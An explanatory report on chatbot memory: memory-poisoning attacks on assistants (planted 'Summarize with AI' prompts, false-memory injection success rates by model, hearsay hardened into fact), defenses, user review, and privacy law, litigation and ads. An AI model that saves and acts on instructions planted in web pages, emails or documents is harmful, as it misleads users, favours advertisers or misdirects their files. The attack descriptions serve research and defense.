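In 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini-powered assistants, using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Some of the attacks planted permanent memories. People have less control over who sends them an invitation than over whether they open a strange file.

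Paz (2025), in *ChatGPT Tainted Memories*, described an attack in which a malicious web page used the victim's existing ChatGPT login to write directly to their memory. The model played no part in saving the memory, so the attack would have worked even if the model ignored all instructions in web pages. Paz's company, LayerX, reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

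In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were using memory injection for marketing. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's chatbot with a request already filled in. Microsoft's security researchers found that some of these requests also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations.

Over 60 days, the researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, law and food. All were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and one sold security products. The most aggressive requests contained an entire advertisement for the assistant to save, including product features and selling points. Free tools make such buttons about as easy to add to a website as any other plugin.

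Search Engine Land, a publication for marketers, presents AI buttons as a convenient way for readers to summarize an article, ask follow-up questions or save the page in their chatbot's memory. The buttons may also help the chatbot associate the site with a topic. A reader might be glad if a chatbot remembered their favorite recipe site, but a reader who clicks "Summarize with AI" has agreed only to a summary.

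These buttons also differ from hidden text on a page because the request reaches the chatbot as the user's own message, so a defense that treats web pages and files as untrusted might miss it. But the request is easier for the user to find. Hovering over the button shows the full link, including the request, although few people inspect a link before asking for a summary.

Microsoft's study found that companies are trying to plant memories, but it doesn't report how many people clicked the companies' links, how many chatbots saved anything, or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft demonstrated the technique with a fictional website, which then appeared among an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. Microsoft says results varied between products and over time, and some methods no longer worked in Copilot.

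The study can't show how common the practice is either, since Microsoft doesn't say how many links it examined. Microsoft counted only links in email, so it would have missed a button that appeared only on a website.

Microsoft's examples of harm are hypothetical. In one, a small business invests its reserves in cryptocurrency on a chatbot's biased advice and goes out of business. Most real effects would probably be much smaller, such as a site appearing among a chatbot's sources slightly more often than it deserves, which would be very hard for a user to notice. Microsoft also notes that many of the sites have comment sections, and a chatbot that treats a site as reliable might treat a stranger's comment there the same way.

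### What the 99.8% figure means

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often chatbots save false memories, retrieve them later and act on them. The paper calls the attack "sleeper memory poisoning" because a planted memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of trials.

Those trials used a reconstruction of ChatGPT. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 a memory tool and instructions modeled on ChatGPT's, with no extra defenses. The model then processed 500 pairs, each combining a document, such as a news article or legal filing, with a false memory about the user's preferences, beliefs or personality.

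The researchers had also used other AI models to refine the attack's wording through about 200 rounds of automated testing. A simpler attack, which put the false memory in a fake user review, worked on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time. The 99.8% success rate therefore applies to a skilled attacker and an undefended system, and most web pages that try to plant a memory would probably succeed much less often.

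In another 200 trials, the false memories were meant to change what an agent did, such as where it sent the user's files. GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of them. When separate software wrote the memories instead of the model, the rates fell to 75.0% for the first group and 46.5% for the second.

A false memory must also be retrieved to have any effect. The researchers mixed false memories with genuine ones, started new conversations, and had another model select the memories that seemed relevant. The table shows results for memories about preferences, beliefs and personality when the user's new request was on a related subject. Each column counts only cases that had passed the previous stage.

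| Model | Saved the false memory | Retrieved it later | Let it affect the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |

Multiplying the three rates for GPT-5.5 suggests that the whole attack would succeed about half the time. The reported rates for the whole attack ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% across the six models. The attack succeeded at most 1% of the time when the new request was unrelated to the false memory. "User prefers Alder boots" is therefore likely to matter when the user buys boots, but very unlikely to affect help with a cover letter.

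For memories meant to change an agent's actions, the rates on related requests ranged from 3.0% to 66.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted these attacks best, mainly because it saved only 6.5% of the false memories. But when it retrieved one, the memory affected its actions 60% of the time.

The software around the model greatly affected how often it saved false memories. In a smaller test with 100 documents, GPT-5.5 saved 97% of them in the setup modeled on ChatGPT, but only 3% and 1% in setups modeled on Claude and Gemini, which had different instructions and memory tools and presented documents differently. The researchers reconstructed the setups partly from leaked instructions, so the setups may not match the real products. The gap still suggests that a company could block many of these attacks without training a new model.

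The researchers also tried some of the attacks on the real websites. They gave each product 25 documents that had already worked against its model in the laboratory. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. This is good evidence that the laboratory results carry over to real products, but because the documents had already worked once, these aren't the success rates of a typical attack. The researchers also checked only whether the memories were saved, not how often they would have changed a later answer.

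Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* describes similar results from New Mexico State University in July 2026. An attack called GhostWriter planted memories in AI agents about 98% of the time, and the agents later acted on them about 60% of the time.

According to O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, experts said in November that most demonstrations of the technique still came from researchers. High success rates in tests don't mean criminals are using it widely. Microsoft's study suggests that advertisers may be the more common source of planted memories for now.

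### Would a user recognize a planted memory?

Microsoft writes that even if users suspected manipulation, they "wouldn't know how to check or fix it." On the same page, it advises them to check what their AI remembers, delete suspicious entries and consider resetting its memory if they have clicked questionable links.

Both statements could be true if the controls work but people can't find them. Microsoft's directions for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace product, take users through six menu items before they reach "Manage saved memories", so finding the page is part of the problem. Users also have to notice the planted entry and realize it is false, preferably before it does harm. No one appears to have tested how often they do this. Pulipaka and colleagues list user review among the defenses they did not evaluate.

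Users can most easily spot a planted memory when the chatbot saves it as a separate entry and announces it immediately, as Gemini did in Rehberger's test. Without a notice, they have to rely on the memory page. The audit by Jarin and colleagues, which included test accounts that had received pasted documents, gives some idea of what those pages omit. In those accounts, the page displayed 38 of the 70 facts ChatGPT had stored, 33 of Copilot's 54, 29 of Claude's 39 and none of Gemini's 37.

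Those facts were true of the invented users, and a planted memory might appear on the page more often or less often than they did. Gemini has since added a memory summary. But if the page shows only about half of what ChatGPT has stored, a user can't rule out a planted memory by reading it. In some of the live Gemini tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Gemini replied that it had saved a memory when no entry was visible, and a user could not have told whether it had saved anything.

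Some false memories are obvious once they are displayed, such as an entry saying that the user is 102 years old and believes the Earth is flat. An entry that names a company as the best source on cryptocurrency should also stand out, because it describes the company rather than the user.

A false memory such as "User prefers Alder boots" is harder to spot, because someone who has been reading about boots might assume they once praised Alder. Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories worked best when they resembled useful background, such as a preference or a requirement at work. The most effective ones are therefore also likely to look the most normal. The researchers found commercial claims among the easiest to plant.

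Users have one advantage over software in spotting false memories, because they know their own preferences. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a filter that screened the content of memories before saving them, and the filter rejected none of 360 false statements. A false statement can read exactly like a true one, so the person it describes may be the only one who can tell the difference, if they read it carefully.

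Microsoft tells users to remove memories "you don't remember creating." This is a poor test in ChatGPT, because Dash, Wu and colleagues and Zaman and Hoque found that users had explicitly requested only about 4% to 5% of saved memories. Someone who followed the advice literally could delete nearly everything, including an accurate record of a peanut allergy. A better test would be whether each entry is true, and whether it leads the chatbot to trust a company, favor a product or carry out a task the user never wanted.

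An altered entry is harder to notice than a new one. If an attacker changed a saved allergy from penicillin to ibuprofen, the entry would still look familiar, and someone skimming the list could easily miss the change.

The timing of a review matters too. The rules that Radware planted took effect with the user's next message, so a person who checked their memories once a month could have weeks of conversations stolen before finding them. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents. Some gradual or delayed attacks looked normal at each step and became apparent only later, so a single check after opening a suspicious file might find nothing wrong.

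If a recommendation seems odd, Microsoft suggests asking the chatbot to explain it and provide references. The user can check the references, but the explanation is less reliable because the chatbot could praise Alder's waterproofing without mentioning the saved preference. If Alder no longer appears when the user asks again in an unpersonalized temporary chat, the memory page is worth checking carefully.

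A complete reset doesn't require the user to recognize anything, but it also deletes every useful memory. It also may not work, because the audit found that deleting Copilot's memories made almost no difference in accounts that had received ordinary chats.

### When a summary replaces the list

On a list of saved memories, "User prefers Alder boots" is a single claim that the user can judge and delete. In a synthesized memory, which ChatGPT now uses for many accounts, that claim might become part of a longer sentence: "The user hikes several times a year, is planning a trip to Scotland and favors Alder boots." The first two claims are true, which makes the false third one more convincing. The memory summary might also leave out the boot preference, even though ChatGPT could still use it.

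Rewriting can also remove signs that a claim was doubtful. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave Mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, a casual, secondhand remark that someone named Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both systems turned the remark into a plain statement of fact in all ten test cases. A third system, which stored the original wording, never did.

The wording affected what AI agents did. When the memory stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, the agents let her do things she had no right to do in 81% of requests. When it said she was "probably" one, the rate was between 0% and 40%, depending on the model. Kwon built these cases by hand, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use. Kwon also points out that without the word "probably", a person inspecting the memory couldn't tell that the claim began as hearsay.

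Mem0 and LangMem store lists of short facts rather than prose summaries, but rewriting can still lose the original wording or source. ChatGPT's background process rewrites its notes repeatedly, which gives it more opportunities to lose the source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) warns that once an agent has summarized a note from the web, the note may look harmless and no longer show where it came from.

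A summary could also weaken a planted memory. A process that rereads years of conversations might drop a single mention of Alder boots as unimportant, or revise it after the user complains about them. An entry on a simple list can stay until somebody deletes it. No one appears to have published a test of whether ChatGPT's new memory spreads planted claims or filters them out.

Even with a summary, ChatGPT's sources might help the user work out where the preference for Alder came from, if they listed the old chat about the buying guide below a recommendation. But OpenAI says the sources may be incomplete, and the user would still have to wonder why a chat about a buying guide had affected the answer.

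### Defenses beyond user review

Users can avoid some planted memories by opening unfamiliar files and web pages in a temporary chat. In ChatGPT, temporary chats are safer with personalization off, because a malicious file can't expose memories that aren't in the conversation. Readers can paste an article's address into such a chat instead of clicking a "Summarize with AI" button, though few will do this every time they want a summary.

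Developers can give the model stricter instructions about what to save. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, carefully refined instructions cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 saved false memories about preferences, beliefs and personality from 99.8% to 1.2%. When the researchers adapted the attack to this defense, the rate rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6.

Simpler instructions worked better when the researchers also marked outside text as untrusted. GPT-5.5 then saved only 2.6% of the false memories, even under the adapted attack, and Claude and Gemini saved almost none. DeepSeek V4 Pro still saved 56.4%. *MemPoison* (2026) found that defenses applied when a memory is saved were much less effective against attacks more complex than a direct false statement.

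Other defenses act later. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes systems that give less weight to memories from untrusted sources, or check a memory just before it influences a decision. *Utility Under Attack* tested ranking memories partly by source and found that this method, with its original settings, worked no better than no defense.

Kwon had more success by giving agents a second source. The three models tested made no wrong decisions when they could look up Alice's permissions in an official directory. A chatbot could likewise look up a bank's phone number or a company's refund policy, but not a preference for boots, because the only reliable source for that is the user.

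Recording where each memory came from would make memories much easier for users to review. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal by the security company Forcepoint to store every memory with its source, a risk score and a record of whether the user confirmed it. The system would need the user's approval to save a new memory that contradicted an old one. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes storing the source separately from the memory's text, so that rewriting the text can't erase the source.

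If the memory page showed this information, the hiker might see "User prefers Alder boots (from a web page you opened on March 3)". That would reveal the problem far more clearly than "User prefers Alder boots" alone. Neither proposal appears to have been tested with ordinary users.

Rehberger recommends that chatbots ask for confirmation before saving a memory, particularly once a conversation contains text from an untrusted source. Asking only in those conversations would reduce the number of confirmation requests. Asking for confirmation is harder when a background process writes the memories, because the user may have left the conversation by then. The chatbot would have to ask the next time the user came back.

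## Privacy complaints and the legal limits of deletion

A user who can't remove something through a chatbot's settings may still have a legal right to make the company remove it. In the European Union that right is broad, and it almost certainly covers memory entries, including those the chatbot inferred. But no regulator appears to have ruled on the memory feature of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot. The best-known privacy cases against chatbot companies are about other problems, and the clearest example of a deletion that didn't take effect came from a copyright lawsuit.

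### Memory, false answers and training

Some privacy complaints about chatbots concern memory, meaning what a chatbot stores about a user and brings up later. Others allege that a chatbot makes false statements about a person to anyone who asks, or that a company trained its model on people's personal data without a legal basis.

Memory entries and false answers need different remedies. A memory entry is text in one account, so the company can find, change and delete it. A false answer about someone may come from the model itself, which contains no sentence about that person for an engineer to correct. Removing someone's data from a trained model is even harder.

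| Case | Kind of complaint | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| noyb against OpenAI, Austria, April 2024 | False answers, and incomplete access to data | Pending |
| noyb against OpenAI, Norway, March 2025 | False answers | Pending |
| Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI, 2024 | Mainly training and transparency | Annulled in March 2026 |
| noyb against Meta, 11 complaints, 2024 | Training | Six lost, five pending |
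| noyb against X, eight complaints, 2024 | Training | Pending |

None of these cases is about memory. The privacy nonprofit noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, brought all of them except the Italian one, and its *Artificial Intelligence* lists the status of its Austrian, Meta and X complaints.

In the Austrian case, ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for Schrems, and OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the error, according to Fortune (2024). noyb also complained that OpenAI hadn't provided the personal data it held. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that OpenAI answered the data request in June 2024, though noyb thought the answer was still incomplete. That September, the Austrian authority decided that the case wasn't its responsibility alone. By January 2025 the complaint had reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission. It was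 still pending in October 2026, almost two and a half years after noyb filed it.

In the Norwegian case, ChatGPT made a much more serious error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked it who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence, as Fortune (2025) reported. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb said the false information remained in the system. A noyb lawyer quoted in Dawn (2025) argued that a "tiny" warning about mistakes doesn't satisfy the legal requirement for accuracy. noyb wants regulators to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. The Irish regulator has led the case since June 2025.

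Holmen couldn't have solved this problem through a memory page, because ChatGPT could have given his neighbors the same answer even if he had deleted everything in his own account.

Italy's regulator fined OpenAI mainly for using personal data to train ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and without properly informing people. It also objected to the handling of a data breach and the lack of age checks. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the court annulled it because Italy lacked jurisdiction, according to reasoning published in May; the court didn't find that OpenAI had followed the law.

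OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024, so Ireland's regulator now usually leads on complaints about OpenAI from across the EU. It would probably handle a complaint about a memory entry too.

### A wrong guess about ADHD

Suppose a parent in France asks a chatbot about their child's ADHD symptoms, and the chatbot saves "User has ADHD," which is false and which the parent never said.

The entry is still the parent's personal data. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and the EU's highest court held in *Nowak* (2017) that this can include opinions and assessments. Because the entry is about health, it probably falls into the special categories of data that companies may process only under stricter conditions, such as explicit consent.

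The right of access lets the parent ask for a copy of their data and an explanation of how the company uses it. The company normally has a month to respond, or up to three for complex requests. This right covers the data the company holds, whether or not a settings page displays it, so in principle it includes the notes behind a memory summary. If Zaman and Hoque are right that ChatGPT's export no longer includes memory entries, a European user could still request them separately. As the Austrian complaint shows, though, the user can't easily tell whether the answer is complete.

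The right to correction lets the parent have the false statement changed without undue delay. They might replace it with "User's child may have ADHD," but that sentence is also the child's personal data, and a parent would usually exercise a young child's rights. Other people mentioned in a user's memory have rights too. An ex-partner could ask OpenAI to correct a false claim about them, but they would first have to suspect that it existed, and OpenAI would have to search the user's account without exposing the user's chats.

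Some inferences, such as "User is an anxious parent," are harder to correct because the user and the company could disagree indefinitely about whether they are accurate. The user might do better to object to the company's use of the inference or ask the company to erase it.

The right to erasure applies if, for example, the company no longer needs the data, the user withdraws consent, or the processing was unlawful. It has exceptions, including for legal claims. If the parent asks the company to delete only the false statement, the company would have to remove the entry and any copy of the claim, such as a sentence in a synthesized profile. It wouldn't have to delete the original chat, which contains accurate questions that the parent may want to keep. If the parent asks it to delete everything about ADHD, the request would also cover the chat and any uploaded school reports.

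No regulator appears to have said whether the company must also stop its software from making the same inference again. But if a background process rereads the chat and restores "User has ADHD," the company again holds false data about the parent, who would have grounds for another complaint.

California's privacy law gives residents similar rights to know, correct and delete their personal information, and it explicitly counts inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information. But the right to delete covers only information that a business collected *from* the consumer. A company could argue that this covers the parent's messages but not a conclusion it drew from them. A parent in California might therefore have a stronger case for correcting the entry than for deleting it.

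### The order to keep deleted chats

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had trained its models on millions of articles without permission. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Engadget, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*).

The news organizations suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be especially likely to delete those chats or make them temporary. The court wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Wang declined OpenAI's request to reconsider. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* explains that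 she thought it was too early to judge whether the order was proportionate.

The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most developers using OpenAI's models, but not to Enterprise or Edu customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with the GDPR and would be difficult to engineer. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected both arguments and noted that OpenAI's terms of service allow it to keep data for legal reasons, as Dataconomy (2025) reported. A few ChatGPT users tried to intervene, but the court denied their requests because they weren't parties to the case.

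On October 9, 2025, the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve new chats as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already preserved, unless they came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts. On October 22, OpenAI said that it was holding some data from April to September 2025 in a separate system and that only a small legal and security team could open it. It also said that it wasn't giving the data to the Times or the court at that time.

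If someone in Ohio deleted a chat about their divorce in July 2025, the chat disappeared from their history, but OpenAI still had a copy in October. No setting in a consumer account would have prevented OpenAI from keeping it.

The audit by Jarin and colleagues found a different failure, in which ChatGPT kept using facts after the user had deleted them. OpenAI said nobody could use the preserved chats except to meet its legal obligations, so they shouldn't have affected ChatGPT's answers. The deletion by the person in Ohio could have passed the auditors' test, because ChatGPT never mentioned the divorce again, even if the chat was still stored.

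OpenAI had to keep Europeans' deleted chats for months too, because the American court order exempted them only at the end. The GDPR lets companies refuse erasure when EU or member-state law requires them to keep data, but an American court order doesn't qualify. The GDPR's separate exception for legal claims might have covered the chats, but no European authority appears to have decided whether it did.

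In its explanation of the order, OpenAI mentions chats and developers' content but not memory entries, so it isn't clear whether it also preserved saved memories that users deleted that summer.

### What regulators have said about memory

No data protection authority appears to have issued a decision or announced an inquiry in 2025 or 2026 specifically about memory in a consumer chatbot. Regulators have discussed memory in publications about AI agents, and much of what they say applies to chatbots too.

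The most direct guidance is AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), which Spain's regulator published in February. It states that an agent's memory must be designed so that people can exercise all their GDPR rights over it, including access, correction and erasure. It also describes memory that keeps a continuously updated profile of the user, very close to synthesized memory, and warns that the profile needs to be relevant, current and free of contradictions. It classes activity logs as a kind of shadow memory that can also hold personal data. However, the guidelines cover organizations that use agents to process personal data, not people using agents at home.

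In July 2026, France's regulator, CNIL, and the country's advisory council on AI, CIANum, published *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*, a note that focuses more on ordinary users. It gives the example of someone who deletes a sensitive file from a folder they share with an AI agent. They may have trouble making sure the agent's memory no longer contains the data, and the agent could use it again later. The same problem arises when a ChatGPT user deletes a clinic's letter but not the chats that discussed it.

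The note suggests separating memories by task, limiting their size, and letting entries expire or replacing them with newer information. Expiry would have helped the ChatGPT user whose "persistent dry cough" stayed in memory with no date, but it would be a poor rule for lasting conditions such as a peanut allergy. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright points out that the note is not binding.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office warned in a January 2026 report that personal assistants could concentrate a lot of personal information and that complex systems could make it harder for people to exercise their rights. According to Inside Privacy, the report is explicitly not guidance.

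The Digital Services Act, another EU law, may have more immediate effects. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026) reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet stricter duties under the act, including assessing risks to users' fundamental rights. Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Insider (*OpenAI способна настроить ChatGPT в соответствии с требованиями ЕС*) that ChatGPT might give users more control over personalization and profiling as a result. His prediction is only an informed guess, because the law wasn't written with chatbots in mind.

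Regulators have got companies to change chatbots without winning a final case. Cross-Border Data Forum notes that OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Regulators might get memory pages changed the same way, long before Ireland decides the noyb complaints.

### Ads chosen from chats and memories

OpenAI and Meta both use chatbot conversations to choose ads, but only OpenAI gives users a specific switch for it.

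On December 16, 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with Meta AI to personalize ads and posts on services such as Facebook and Instagram. It had announced the change that October, and users could opt out only by not using Meta AI. The change didn't initially apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to choose ads. Where the change applies, deleting something from Meta AI's memory doesn't opt a user out of it.

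ChatGPT's ads, which can draw on past chats and memories, began in the United States in February 2026 and reached 31 European countries on August 24, according to A1.ro's *ChatGPT introduce reclame pe platformă și în România* (2026). A user who has asked about recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says ads help pay for free access.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, describes several controls:

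| What the user does | Effect on ads |
|---|---|
| Turns off "Past chats and memory" in the ad settings | Past chats and memories no longer help choose ads |
| Turns off "Personalize ads" | Ads still appear, based on the current chat |
| Deletes ad data | Clears the history of ads and the topics used to choose them, but not chats |
| Uses a temporary chat | No ads appear |
| Chooses the free plan without ads | No ads, but fewer messages and features |

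Turning memory off also stops ChatGPT from using memories for ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* reports that this option was grayed out in the writer's account because memory was off. But someone who wants ChatGPT to remember their dinner preferences without showing them food ads based on those preferences has to find the separate ad settings.

If ChatGPT has remembered that a user is planning a wedding, its ad system may separately store a wedding topic. OpenAI provides a different button for deleting ad topics and doesn't say whether deleting the memory also removes them. The data may stay on its servers for up to 30 days after the user presses that button.

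Remembered details might also affect ads indirectly. When OpenAI personalizes ads, it can use ChatGPT's personalized answers in the current chat. If ChatGPT mentions a remembered wedding in an answer about hotels, the user could then see an ad for wedding venues. OpenAI doesn't say whether this can still happen when the user has turned off "Past chats and memory" but left personalized ads on.

In Europe, OpenAI's privacy policy requires the user's consent for personalized ads, which may draw on earlier chats. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, explains that generic ads, which use the current chat and details such as location, rely on "legitimate interest" under the GDPR, which doesn't require prior consent. According to OpenAI's help page in October, personalized ads weren't initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so OpenAI seems to have written the policy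 for a feature that most Europeans don't yet have.

OpenAI says that it keeps chats and memories from advertisers, and that ads don't influence answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as health. These protections are meaningful, but they don't address US Senator Ed Markey's warning to OpenAI and six other companies in January 2026 that advertising could exploit the emotional connection people form with chatbots. A company can do this without showing advertisers the conversation, by using what someone confided to choose which ad to show.

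### On by default, deleted within 30 days

The companies have a reasonable case for turning memory on by default. People rarely know in advance which details will matter, and many would never find the setting if it were off. Those users would have to repeat details such as their diet or job in every chat, and a chatbot can't look up a conversation from last month that it didn't save. The companies also point out that anyone who dislikes memory can turn it off.

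The EU's GDPR, by contrast, requires companies to process, by default, only the personal data they need for each specific purpose. CNIL and the French council note that it isn't always easy to show why an AI system needs everything it collects, particularly if it collects the data to anticipate future requests. A company could answer that personalization is itself the purpose, but the rule would then limit very little, because almost any detail might be useful someday.

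The paper *Memory as cookies?* argues that EU rules on cookies should apply to AI memory stored on a user's own phone or computer because, like cookies, it is used to recognize people and track their behavior. Those rules generally require consent unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. The main chatbots keep their memories on company servers, so the argument wouldn't apply to most of what they store.

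When OpenAI extended memory to past chats in 2025, it left the feature off by default in much of Europe. If it published how many people there turned the feature on, we would have much better evidence of what users want. People who leave a feature on by default may like it or may not know it exists. Studies have found that people rarely look for these controls, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss.

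The dispute over deletion is partly about how long to keep deleted data, and whether 30 days is reasonable. OpenAI says it keeps logs of deleted memories to investigate abuse or faults, and a company does need some time for that. In the Times case, it defended the same period as a protection for users, since the alternative was to keep their chats indefinitely. The news organizations replied that routine deletion could destroy evidence. But a month is a long time for someone who has just deleted a chat about an affair, especially if ChatGPT can still bring it up.

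OpenAI could address most of that concern without shortening the period by moving chats and memories into a restricted system, like the one in the Times case, as soon as users delete them.
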